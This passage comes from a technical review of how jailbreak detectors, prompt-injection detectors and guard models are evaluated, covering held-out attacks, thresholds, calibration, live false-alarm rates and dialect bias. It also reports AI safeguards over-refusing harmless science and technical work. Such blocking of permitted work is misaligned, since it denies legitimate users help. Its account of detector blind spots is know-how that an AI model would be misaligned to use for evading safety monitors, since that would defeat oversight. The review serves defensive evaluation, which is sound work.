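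The best correctness models were right 79% to 84% of the time about whether a guard's decision was correct. For Qwen3Guard, though, the best one did better than always trusting the guard on only 6 of the 13 datasets. The correctness models that returned probabilities were also poorly calibrated on new data, with an average gap of at least 20 points between confidence and accuracy. The best results came from GPT-5.4, which was given examples from the datasets other than the one being tested. GPT-5.4 may still have seen the test dataset in training. The 13 datasets also include both "bipia" and "bipia_code", so the examples used when testing one may have included data from a closely related dataset.

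#### Holding out attacks

Splitting by attack family tests whether a classifier can catch a method absent from its training data. Fomin went further and left whole categories out of training. Detection of plain harmful requests fell from 71% to 45%, because the two datasets in that category resemble each other and the classifier could no longer train on one when tested on the other. Detection of jailbreaks barely changed (71% to 70%).

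How unfamiliar a new attack is depends on how closely it resembles the most similar attack in the training data. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) held out each of eleven attack sources in turn, across 330 configurations. Unlike a jailbreak detector, their system, Persist-3, monitors a stream of attack prompts and raises an alarm when the recent ones don't fit any known source. They set its threshold using only known sources.

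Persist-3 detected the new source in 46% of streams, and a variant that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected it in 65%. Neither raised an alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source. Across the eleven attacks, the detection rate rose with distance from the nearest known source (correlation 0.98). A jailbreak detector may easily catch attacks that closely resemble its training families, so a report on held-out families should describe how similar they are to the training families. The number of families also matters, because with only eleven, the interval around Persist-3's 46% runs from 34% to 63%.

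A test set of held-out attacks also needs benign prompts in the same format. Akhi added 24 examples of two missing attack types to the training data, and the detector's accuracy on a test of those types rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. But on a separate set, its accuracy on harmless encoded prompts fell from 92% to 9%, apparently because it had learned to flag the encoding itself. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests new subject matter and new formatting separately because new formatting mostly causes false alarms on benign prompts.

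#### Holding out later items

A date split most closely matches conditions after release, when a classifier receives prompts written after its training ended. If accuracy falls, it is unclear from the split alone whether new attacks, new topics or new users were responsible. A date split also requires the date of each item, which can be much earlier than the dataset's release date. JailbreakBench came out in 2024, but 18 of its 100 harmful requests come from AdvBench, a 2023 dataset, and 27 more come from HarmBench and a related competition.

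### Did one detector memorize its test?

In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) compared a detector they built from three small neural networks with others, including version 2 of Protect AI's prompt-injection detector. Protect AI's detector had an F1 of 1.000 on 50 prompts generated by a language model, a set that overlaps with public data, but an F1 of 0.000 on JailbreakBench's 200 items. Neves and colleagues consider this evidence of memorization and of a complete failure to generalize to newer attacks.

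However, those 200 items are 100 plain harmful requests and 100 benign ones on the same topics, with no attack prompts, which Chao and colleagues keep in a separate collection. A prompt-injection detector is not designed to flag plain harmful requests. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes the model as a detector of prompt injections only and states that it "does not detect jailbreak attacks".

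Fomin's results support this explanation. The same detector caught 73.6% of jailbreaks but flagged none of the plain requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, which supply almost half of JailbreakBench's harmful items. Given its scope, we would therefore expect it to score zero on JailbreakBench whether or not it had memorized anything.

Other tests suggest uneven performance more than memorization. Two years after its release, the detector scored 93.6% on Akhi's newly built test set. That score somewhat overstates its ability, because it also flagged 44 of 50 harmless encoded prompts in Akhi's separate test. It caught only 22 of 60 human-written injections in a public set from 2023, which would be unexpected if it had memorized public data. Protect AI reports a smaller drop, from 99.9% accuracy on its evaluation data to 95.3% on prompts from datasets it had not trained on. Neves and colleagues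 would have to match the 50 prompts to the detector's training data to demonstrate memorization, and they report no such match.

The F1 of 0.000 also cannot be the highest over all thresholds, as Neves and colleagues describe it. A threshold low enough to flag all 200 items would catch all 100 harmful ones with 100 false alarms, for an F1 of 2 × 100 / (2 × 100 + 100), or 0.667. The maximum must be at least that high, so 0.000 must come from a fixed threshold or an incomplete search.

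GuardNet's F1 of 0.714 on these items is only slightly better than flagging everything, and its false-positive rate is 0.53. Neves and colleagues call the test blind, but they picked the threshold that gave the highest F1 on those same 200 items, even though they warn against tuning on the final test set. The threshold also made a large difference on the 50-prompt set, where GuardNet's F1 was 0.77 at the default threshold and 0.92 at a tuned one.

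### Ten guard models and 145 new prompts

A larger study raised the same suspicion about guard models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten of them on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new. All nine models in the paper's comparison table were less accurate on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard was the most accurate on the public prompts, but its accuracy fell by 57 points on the new ones.

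Part of the gap comes from the mix of prompts. About 38% of the public prompts were benign, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones (7%). A model that rarely flags anything gets most benign prompts right, so it loses accuracy when they make up a smaller share. The last column below estimates each model's accuracy on the new set, assuming it handles harmful and benign prompts each as well as it did on the public set.

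| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | Expected from the mix alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 52% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 52% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 51% |
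| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 27% |

The mix accounts for nearly all of Llama Guard 3 8B's 26-point drop. The model caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set. For Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, the mix accounts for almost none of the drop, so the new harmful prompts must have been harder for them, less familiar, or both.

The 145 new prompts were hard. Young wrote many of them to sound like ordinary business or research requests, while many public prompts are openly harmful. One new prompt comes from someone who claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get access to a vendor database, which some people would label benign. Some public prompts were hard too. At least seven of the ten models failed on each of 291 prompts, and only 145 prompts were new, so at least 146 of the 291 were public.

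Difficulty probably explains much of the remaining gap, but familiarity with the public prompts may also matter. Qwen3Guard led on those prompts but fell behind four of the other models on new ones. It may have been trained on the public prompts, or it may rely on the blunt style they share. To separate these explanations, Young would need to test it on new prompts in the same style. If it did well, contamination from training on the public prompts would be an unlikely cause. Young acknowledges that the study cannot prove contamination.

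The study recommends judging guard models by how well they generalize instead of by their overall accuracy, and ranks Granite Guardian 3.2 5B first because its accuracy drops only 6.5 points on new prompts. That model classified about half of the harmful prompts and two-thirds of the benign ones correctly. Random guessing would show no drop, so accuracy on new prompts is a more useful measure than the size of the drop, provided that the test includes enough benign prompts to reveal false alarms.

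### Public and private test sets

Anyone can rerun a public test, inspect its labels and find mistakes, such as items that don't fit the detector's purpose. Chao and colleagues published their attack prompts because many earlier papers had withheld theirs, which made those results impossible to reproduce. They also hope that developers will use the prompts to train defenses, which would make chatbots safer but would also make the prompts less useful as a test.

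A private set avoids this problem but gives other researchers less reason to trust the results. Young withheld the detailed prompt templates to prevent misuse, so others cannot fully check the labels or measure how much harder the new prompts are. Private prompts are not necessarily new, either. The 50 prompts in Neves and colleagues' private set came from a language model that may have reproduced well-known attacks. Each time someone runs a private set through a hosted service, the provider also receives the items.

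For a comparison that others will rely on, it is best to use both public and private test data. The public part lets other people reproduce the result. If the private part has the same labeling rules, attack families and share of benign prompts, a lower score on it is easier to interpret. The testers can publish the private items when they retire them and write new ones by the same method. Until then, an outside reviewer can check a sample of the labels.

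## Thresholds, prevalence and the choice of metric

Even on clean test data, the ranking of two classifiers can change with the metric. Some common metrics depend on the proportion of harmful items in the test set, and others average over thresholds that no product would use.

### How F1 depends on prevalence

F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). Suppose a test set has N items and a share p of them is harmful. A classifier with a TPR of t and an FPR of f then produces these counts:

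- TP = N × p × t
- FN = N × p × (1 − t)
- FP = N × (1 − p) × f

Substituting them into the formula and dividing the top and bottom by N × p gives

F1 = 2t / (1 + t + f × (1 − p)/p)

Prevalence affects F1 only through (1 − p)/p, the number of benign items for each harmful one, which multiplies the FPR. This ratio is 1 when half the items are harmful and 99 when 1% are, so the same FPR lowers F1 far more when harmful items are rare.

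The table applies this to 10,000 messages. The counts are for a classifier with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.05. The last column gives the F1 of a stricter classifier with a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.01.

| Harmful share | TP | FN | FP | F1 | F1 of the stricter classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 800 | 200 | 450 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1% | 80 | 20 | 495 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

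Both classifiers are the same in every row. The stricter one has a clearly lower F1 than the other on a balanced test set, an equal F1 when 10% of messages are harmful, and a much higher F1 when 1% are. F1 on a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide for a product in which 1% of messages are harmful.

Readers can often undo the effect. If a paper gives recall, F1 and the harmful share, the FPR follows:

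f = p/(1 − p) × (2t/F1 − 1 − t)

In the cybersecurity part of PolyGuard, for instance, Kang and colleagues report similar F1 scores for WildGuard (0.80) and Llama Guard 3 8B (0.82), but their recalls are 0.86 and 0.70. If half the items are unsafe, the implied false positive rates are about 29% for WildGuard and 1% for Llama Guard. With the same error rates and a prevalence of 1%, F1 would be 0.06 for WildGuard and 0.47 for Llama Guard.

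TPR and FPR don't depend on the ratio of harmful to benign items, so a report that gives both lets readers work out F1 for their own traffic. Both rates can still change if that traffic contains different kinds of items.

### What each metric rewards

| Metric | What raises it | What it can hide | Changes with prevalence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Catching harm with few false alarms at one threshold | Which kind of error is more common | Yes |
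| AUROC | Scoring harmful items above benign ones, over all thresholds | Failure at low FPRs | No |
| AUPRC | Filling the highest scores with harmful items | How the classifier does at the threshold in use | Yes |
| Recall alone | Flagging more | All false alarms | No |
| TPR at a fixed FPR | Catching harm within a false-alarm budget | Results at other budgets, and whether the threshold holds on other traffic | No |

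AUROC is the average TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 1, so performance at FPRs below 5% counts for only a twentieth of the range. A detector that caught nothing at FPRs below 5% and everything at higher FPRs would have an AUROC of 0.95, but it would be useless for a product that can tolerate an FPR of at most 1%. A partial AUROC, computed only over low FPRs, reduces the problem but still averages over several thresholds.

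AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over all levels of recall. It depends on prevalence because precision does. Random scores give an AUPRC roughly equal to the harmful share, so an AUPRC of 0.5 is no better than chance on a balanced set but far above chance on a set with 1% harmful items. AUPRC is therefore a fair way to compare two classifiers on the same test set, as Markov and colleagues did, but not to compare one classifier's results across test sets with different prevalence.

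A classifier that flags everything has a recall of 1, so recall alone does not show how many benign prompts a guardrail blocks. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object that evaluations focus on how many attacks are stopped and often overlook these blocked benign prompts. They report the false positive rate alongside the share of attacks that get past the guardrail, which for a prompt filter is 1 − recall.

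Wang and colleagues also use the attack success rate, which counts an attack only if the chatbot then gives a harmful reply. This measures the whole system, so the guardrail's score also reflects requests that the chatbot would have refused anyway. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a large set of jailbreak attempts. The chatbot blocked 14% of them alone and 95% with classifiers checking its input and output. The classifiers clearly account for most of the blocking, but 95% is not their TPR because it includes attempts that the chatbot would have refused without them.

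TPR at a fixed low FPR is the most useful of these metrics for choosing a classifier that will run on live traffic, because the number of false alarms that users or reviewers will tolerate is usually the limiting factor. Computing it requires classifier scores and many benign items. With 500 benign prompts and a maximum FPR of 1%, only five prompts determine the threshold.

### Setting a threshold and freezing it

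The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect benign items that resemble the product's traffic, remove duplicates, and divide them into a calibration set and an evaluation set.
2. Choose a false-positive budget a, such as 1%.
3. Score the calibration set and put the threshold at its (1 − a) quantile. With 1,000 items and a budget of 1%, this is the 11th-highest score, so that ten items lie above it.
4. Freeze the threshold. Then run the harmful test items and the benign evaluation set, and report the TPR and the realized FPR.

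A common shortcut is to choose the threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate (FPR) on the test set's own benign items. This doesn't test whether the threshold would keep the FPR near 1% on other data.

The calibration set must contain only benign messages. If 15 of the 1,000 items are harmful messages that nobody noticed, and they get the highest scores, the 11th-highest score belongs to a harmful message and the frozen threshold will miss others like it. Tied scores can also push the realized FPR far from the budget. If a language model rates every text 0, 0.5 or 1, for example, a threshold can only fall between those values.

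If a classifier scores a reply as the chatbot writes it, a threshold set on short exchanges can produce more false alarms on long ones. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier, for example, produces a score after every token (a word or piece of a word) and stops the reply as soon as one score crosses the threshold, so a long reply has more chances to be stopped than a short one.

Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds, one for the input classifier and one for the output classifier, and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three FPR limits. On single questions from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, the FPR could be at most 5%. It could exceed the unguarded chatbot's by at most 0.5 points on WildChat's longer conversations and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. A single limit for all benign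 text would have hidden the differences between these three sets.

### Curated thresholds on real users' prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues measured how badly a threshold can fail when the calibration prompts are unlike the traffic. They tested four detectors that use a language model's internal state:

- MTK (manifold trajectory kinetics) compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them benign. It flags prompts whose pattern of nearest neighbors is unusual for a benign prompt.
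- GradSafe compares gradients, which describe how the model's weights would change in response to a prompt, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the activations.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on MTK's reference prompts.

The baseline, windowed perplexity, uses only the text and measures how improbable short stretches of it are under a language model. The researchers ran all five with Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B on twelve attack families.

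Each detector's threshold was first set for a false positive rate (FPR) of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On benign prompts from ToxicChat, which real users wrote, MTK's FPR was 11.6% with Llama-3, 23.6% with Llama-2, 25.2% with Vicuna and 27.2% with Mistral. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model had an FPR above 5%.

With only 200 calibration prompts, the realized FPR could reach about 9% by chance, but 16 of the 20 combinations exceeded that on ToxicChat. When the researchers calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, its FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold. A larger calibration set would not have solved the problem, because Dolly prompts score lower than real users' prompts. For MTK and the probe, this may be partly because Dolly also supplied some of the benign reference prompts.

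The loose thresholds also made detection look better than it was. With the Dolly threshold, MTK caught 96.5% of attacks on Llama-2, averaged over the twelve families, but it also flagged nearly a quarter of ToxicChat's benign prompts. After recalibration on about 1,000 real prompts, its FPR was 5.4% and its average TPR fell to 57%. Published detection rates that rely on a curated benign set may be inflated in the same way.

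#### High AUROC, few detections

Recalibration brought the false alarms under control and exposed large gaps between attack families, most clearly for the SAA family. With Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 on SAA but a TPR of 0.002 at the 5% false-alarm budget, so it caught 1 prompt in 500. With Llama-2, the AUROC was 0.942 and the TPR was 0.114.

The Llama-2 failure is more sensitive to calibration than the Llama-3 failure. On Llama-2, the TPR jumps from 0.114 to 1 when the realized FPR rises from 5.4% to 7.6%, because the attack prompts' scores are bunched just below the threshold. A slightly different calibration sample could have given the opposite result.

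The researchers rebuilt the SAA family with 850 different requests, and MTK with Llama-3 caught only 0.7% of the new prompts. When they removed the attack text and left the plain harmful requests, it caught 96.9%, although a jailbreak detector should catch more prompts with the attack text than without it.

At a budget of 1%, none of the four internal detectors had an average TPR above 0.416 with any language model. The results for Llama-2 show how little AUROC predicts:

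| Detector (Llama-2) | Mean AUROC | Mean TPR, 5% budget | Mean TPR, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.950 | 0.705 | 0.363 |
| GradSafe | 0.937 | 0.697 | 0.220 |
| MTK | 0.935 | 0.570 | 0.125 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.893 | 0.488 | 0.079 |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.574 | 0.252 | 0.171 |

At the 1% budget, the perplexity baseline catches more than MTK, even though its AUROC alone would be a reason to discard it. It does so by detecting every SAA prompt, while missing most of the other families. The baseline and MTK would complement each other, which is not apparent from either average.

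The averages need some care because they count each family equally, whether it has 500 prompts or 19, and three of the twelve families are small variants of one method. The evaluation set has 500 benign prompts, so a realized FPR of 1% means five false alarms. Tehabsim and colleagues warn against reading their results as a ranking because they had to adapt HiddenDetect, and had to adapt GradSafe for every model except Llama-2. The per-family results are more informative. Of the 16 combinations of internal detector and language model, 11 had at least one sizable family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a TPR under 0.20 at the 5% budget.

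#### Seeds and reference prompts

MTK's developers released it with one random seed for each language model. The seed determines which reference prompts MTK uses, which attack prompts go into the test, and the random part of MTK's final scoring step. Tehabsim and colleagues ran about 50 seeds for each model. The released seed ranked second by mean AUROC for Llama-2 and first for the other three models.

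The researchers do not speculate about why the released seeds scored so well. If the seeds had been chosen without regard to the scores, the chance of a result this good would be less than one in a million, so someone probably chose them for their performance. That would be legitimate if the choice was based on separate validation data, but using the test prompts would be tuning on the test set. Either way, one seed is too few. With Mistral, MTK's TPR on SAA was 1 at the released seed, but the median over 50 seeds was 0.303. The TPR still ranged from 0 to 1 when the researchers kept the test prompts fixed and redrew only the reference prompts.

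They then replaced 200 of the 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA and recalibrated the threshold. With Llama-3, the TPR on SAA rose from 0.002 to 1, while the average over the other eleven families fell from 0.785 to 0.727. With Mistral, the TPR on SAA fell from 0.438 to 0.324, and the average over the other families fell from 0.472 to 0.095. Replacing the same number with ordinary malicious prompts changed the results much less. A developer who patches a detector against one attack therefore has to retest it on all the others at the same budget.

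The study has other limits. The attacks were all public prompts that nobody had adapted to the detectors, so a determined attacker would probably do better. ToxicChat and WildChat are only stand-ins for a particular product's traffic, and WildChat's benign labels came from an automatic process. The language models are small and several generations old. The TPRs measure how many attack prompts were detected, not how much harm was prevented. When the researchers read 40 replies that HarmBench's evaluator had marked as harmful, only three contained harmful content that someone could act on. None of this weakens the main result about thresholds, which depends only on benign prompts and appeared with nearly every detector.

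### Scores as probabilities

Calibration can also mean that scores work as probabilities, so that about 80% of texts scoring around 0.8 are harmful. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the items into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of harmful items, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of items:

ECE = Σ (items in bin / all items) × |share harmful − average score|

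On moderation data, a classifier can have a small ECE even if its scores are badly misleading for the texts that get flagged, because most texts have low scores. Suppose 900 of 1,000 texts have scores averaging 0.10, and 5% of them are harmful. The other 100 have scores averaging 0.90, and 60% of them are harmful. The ECE is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30, or 0.075. The gap between the average score and the harmful share is six times as large for the high-scoring texts, but they contribute less to the ECE because there are fewer of them. ECE also doesn't measure whether a classifier can tell harmful texts from benign ones, so a classifier that gives every text a score equal to the prevalence is useless but has an ECE of 0.

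Like F1, calibration depends on prevalence. If a classifier is calibrated on a balanced test set, 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 are harmful, which is odds of four to one. If only 1% of live messages are harmful and nothing else changes, those odds fall by a factor of 99, and a text with the same score has about a 4% probability of being harmful. Scores that are calibrated overall can also be miscalibrated for a subgroup.

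Temperature scaling is a common way to improve calibration. Most classifiers compute a raw number z, called a logit, and convert it to a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

The classifier's score is the sigmoid of z/T, where z is the text's logit and T is normally 1. Temperature scaling picks another positive T that makes the scores fit labeled data better. Raising T to 2 lowers the score of a text with z = 2 from 0.88 to 0.73 and raises the score of a text with z = −2 from 0.12 to 0.27.

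The score is above 0.5 exactly when z is positive. Dividing z by a positive number does not change its sign, so every decision at the 0.5 threshold stays the same, however much the ECE improves. The order of the texts does not change either, so AUROC and AUPRC stay the same. TPR at a fixed FPR also stays the same, provided that the tester recomputes the quantile on the new scores.

Other frozen thresholds give different decisions after scaling. Before scaling, a text crossed a threshold of 0.8 if z was above 1.39. With T = 2, it needs a z above 2.77, which corresponded to a score of 0.94 before scaling, so the classifier flags fewer texts. Temperature scaling also cannot correct for a change in prevalence. That correction adds a constant to z, about −4.6 when the harmful share goes from 50% to 1%, and unlike temperature scaling it changes decisions at 0.5.

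### Classifiers that return no score

When a service returns only a verdict, the tester cannot compute AUROC, AUPRC or ECE, or move the threshold. Kang and colleagues left out score-based metrics partly because scores were missing and partly because the token probabilities of guard models like Llama Guard may not be calibrated. The second reason is weaker, because AUPRC and quantile thresholds depend only on the order of the scores and do not require calibration.

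A fair comparison is still possible at the service's own operating point. Suppose a service flags 3% of benign messages and 70% of harmful ones. The tester uses the calibration set to set each scored classifier's threshold for an FPR of 3%, then compares TPRs. If a scored classifier catches 75% of the harmful messages and its realized FPR is also close to 3%, it is better than the service at that point. The result does not extend to other FPRs. If the scored classifier has to run at an FPR of 1% in the product, the service has no matching setting to compare it with.

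Comparing the scored classifier's best F1 over all thresholds with the service's single F1 unfairly favors the classifier, because that best F1 is the highest of many results on the test data.

Some verdict-only systems do have a rough control. A service that returns a few severity levels has one operating point for each level, and a language model acting as a judge can be given stricter or looser instructions. It is hard to reach a chosen operating point by changing the instructions, as the very different results of Fomin's four instructions showed. Testers should choose the severity level or instructions on the calibration set, as they would a threshold.

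### False alarms on live traffic

Developers rarely have labels for live traffic, so they mostly publish flag rates. Anthropic has published several for the classifiers that protect Claude against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first three rows below come from Sharma and colleagues and the other four from Cunningham and colleagues.

| System | Refused on live traffic |
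|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | About 44% |
| 2025 improved version | About 1.74% |
| 2025 version for chemical weapons only | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
| 2026 rebuild of the 2025 design | 0.073% |
| 2026 classifier reading prompt and reply together | 0.038% |
| 2026 two-stage system | 0.036% |
| 2026 final system with probe | 0.050% |

The prototype shows that tuning for robustness alone can make a chatbot too restrictive to release as a product. Nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions, but the prototype turned away 44% of the chatbot's traffic.

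The 0.38% figure comes from 5,000 randomly chosen conversations on Claude.ai, or about 19 extra refusals. The 0.050% figure comes from a shadow deployment, in which the classifier runs on live traffic without affecting it, from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. Cunningham and colleagues present the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% as progress, but the two systems covered different topics and protected different models, and one rate was measured per conversation and the other per query. Their rebuild of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the new architecture accounts for little of the drop. Two of their intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one.

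When harm is rare, the flag rate is roughly an upper limit on the false positive rate. The true false positive rate could be much lower, since some flags are presumably correct. The flag rate gives no information about misses. To estimate those, Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack the systems and counted serious vulnerabilities. They found one in about 198,000 attempts on the final system and five in 569,000 on the two-stage system. These counts are too small to tell the two systems apart.

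Thresholds also transferred well in these systems. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the older design and of the single classifier for prompt and reply so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and both refused less than that on live traffic. It probably helped that WildChat consists of real conversations, unlike the Dolly prompts that led to errors with Tehabsim and colleagues' detectors. For a two-stage system, readers also need to know which stage a figure describes. The final system's probe passes 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and a tester who counted those cases as flags would report a rate 110 times too high.

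#### When another classifier supplies the labels

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that asks Claude, after each reply, for a short assessment of whether the conversation is potentially harmful. With Claude Fable 5, at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, this flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful and 94% of those it labels high priority.

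The labels come from the stronger classifier, so the 78% is a rate of agreement with that classifier. Harmful conversations that it misses are labelled benign, so if self-assessment catches one, it counts as a false alarm. This may well happen, since Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

An FPR of 1% would be high for a system that blocks replies, but self-assessment includes a priority score for human review, though the workload could still be large. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, a TPR of 78% and an FPR of 1% would make about 7% of flags correct, so reviewers would need the priority score to decide where to start.

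#### Relative improvements and single topics

Other published figures give only a relative change. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries to Claude Fable 5 at launch, and a less capable model answered them instead. Anthropic's update announcement, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), says that the new classifier reduced these fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

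Nobody can convert an 85% reduction into an FPR without the starting rate. It is also unclear what counts as a false positive. Anthropic deliberately blocks research that could serve both medicine and weapons, so when it blocks a virologist doing such research, the flag is correct under its policy but a false alarm to the virologist. The policy also blocks some requests that are very likely benign as a safety margin, and Anthropic acknowledges in its developer documentation that safeguards tuned first for robustness sometimes stop benign technical work. Its support page lists biology among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but gives no figures.

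A low average flag rate can hide a high rate in one field. If 0.2% of queries concern one specialty, a system that flags 0.05% of all queries could be flagging a quarter of the queries in that specialty. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals increased more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set their probe and their external classifiers to the same 0.1% flag rate on WildChat, and the probe still flagged more benign scientific requests than the classifiers did.

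*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes an extreme case in which Fable 5's safeguards interfered with independent tests. The model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. This score is not a false positive rate, but the questions are harmless, and a drop that large would not show up in an average over all traffic. Developers who publish a false positive rate for production traffic should therefore also publish the rate for the fields closest to the prohibited topic, where false alarms are most likely.

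## Subgroup slices and score-based bias metrics

Slices show whether a classifier makes more errors on some kinds of text than on others. Testers usually define slices in one of five ways.

| Slice by | Question it answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Group mentioned | Does the classifier treat a word like "gay" or "Muslim" as a sign of abuse? | Texts about different groups also differ in other ways |
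| Author's dialect or identity | Does it flag some people's ordinary speech more often? | Testers rarely know who wrote a text |
| Language | Does it work outside English? | Translations may not resemble what people write |
| Harm category | Which harms does it miss? | Benign items usually have no category |
| Attack family | Which jailbreak methods does it miss? | Benign items belong to no family |

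Slices by harm category or attack family usually contain only harmful items, so they give a TPR for each harm or attack, as in Tehabsim and colleagues' results, but no FPR. PolyGuard is an exception for harm categories because it also includes safe counterparts.

Language slices are hard to interpret if the items differ in content as well as language. *AfriGuard* (2026) avoids this by testing guard models on prompts in ten African languages and on English versions of the same prompts, with the local details kept in both. A performance gap between the two versions comes from the language, unless the translation changed the meaning. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) also tests guard models on African languages, in fully localized and cross-lingual settings, but warns against treating its results as a definitive measure of safety in real use.

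### The group a text mentions

The group a text mentions is easy to confuse with the group its author belongs to. Someone who writes "my Muslim neighbors are lovely" may not be Muslim, and a Black user who tweets about dinner in African American English mentions no group. A classifier can get one of these texts right and the other wrong, so mentioned groups and author groups need separate slices.

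*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services on texts about eight groups. The services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. In the most extreme result, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. Only 200 of the 400 were hateful, so at least 185 flags were false alarms. Across services, false alarms were common on texts about Black and LGBTQ people, while hate speech against disabled people often went undetected.

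The tests date from 2024, and the services may have changed since. Comparing groups this way also assumes that their texts are equally difficult to classify. If the benign statements about one group include more borderline cases, that group's FPR will be higher even if the classifier ignores group names. Matched sentences that differ only in the group name avoid this problem.

### The author's dialect and identity

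Most of the evidence on author subgroups concerns African American English (AAE), a variety of English common among Black Americans. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five Twitter datasets. They compared how often the classifiers flagged tweets by users whose language resembled AAE and tweets by users whose language resembled that of white Americans. Tweets from the AAE group had the higher flag rate in 9 of 11 comparisons. One classifier marked 17% of that group's tweets as offensive, compared with 6.5% of the other group's.

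These are flag rates, not FPRs, because nobody had labeled the tweets as harmful or benign. Part of the gap could reflect how often each group uses certain words. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing the same slur or swear word, most gaps shrank and a few reversed. *How AI Fails* (2025), a small demonstration by a single author, does measure FPR, which was higher for AAE at every threshold except the extremes.

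Even an FPR can be misleading if the labels are biased. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) report in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that annotators' toxicity ratings correlate strongly with signs of AAE. Suppose a classifier flags 100 of 1,000 benign AAE tweets, but annotators had wrongly labeled 60 of those 100 as toxic. The measured FPR is 40/940, or about 4%, although the true rate is 10%, because the test counts the 60 mislabeled tweets as true positives.

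Paired texts get around both problems, since each pair has the same content and should have the same label. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had GPT-5.4 rewrite 4,616 image-generation prompts in five English dialects, and ran three text filters on all versions. The results for AAE were as follows:

| Filter | FPR, standard English | FPR, AAE | TPR, standard English | TPR, AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
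| NSFW-T | 15.6% | 32.4% | 71.6% | 88.1% |
| LatentGuard | 3.8% | 8.1% | 37.3% | 52.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.2% | 0.1% | 30.0% | 26.9% |

The first two filters flagged both harmful and benign prompts more often in AAE, while OpenAI's missed slightly more harmful ones. The problem is the doubled FPR. Kim and colleagues describe LatentGuard's higher TPR as over-flagging, but flagging a harmful prompt is correct.

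The researchers tested whether the filters were reacting to dialect or just to unfamiliar text by adding typos to the standard prompts until their embedding distance from the originals matched that of the dialect versions. Typos barely changed NSFW-T's FPR, so its increase on dialect prompts seems to come from the dialect itself. But typos raised LatentGuard's FPR by 3.1 points, which could explain most of its 4.3-point rise on dialect prompts.

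Other dialects gave different results. NSFW-T's false positive rate reached 44% on Chicano English and fell by about 8 points on Jamaican English. OpenAI's service caught 32% of harmful prompts in standard German and 24% in Bavarian. No native speakers checked the dialect prompts, so real users' prompts might produce larger or smaller gaps.

#### Reclaimed slurs

With reclaimed slurs, the group mentioned and the author's group both matter. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community judged each post, and about 59% counted as reclaimed use. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post. The tested systems' agreement with the community's labels ranged from a kappa of −0.10 to 0.30 and was lowest for the n-word.

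However, the annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group. A classifier given only the text lacks this information, and the same words from an outsider might be an insult. WildGuard was also designed for chatbot prompts, not social media posts.

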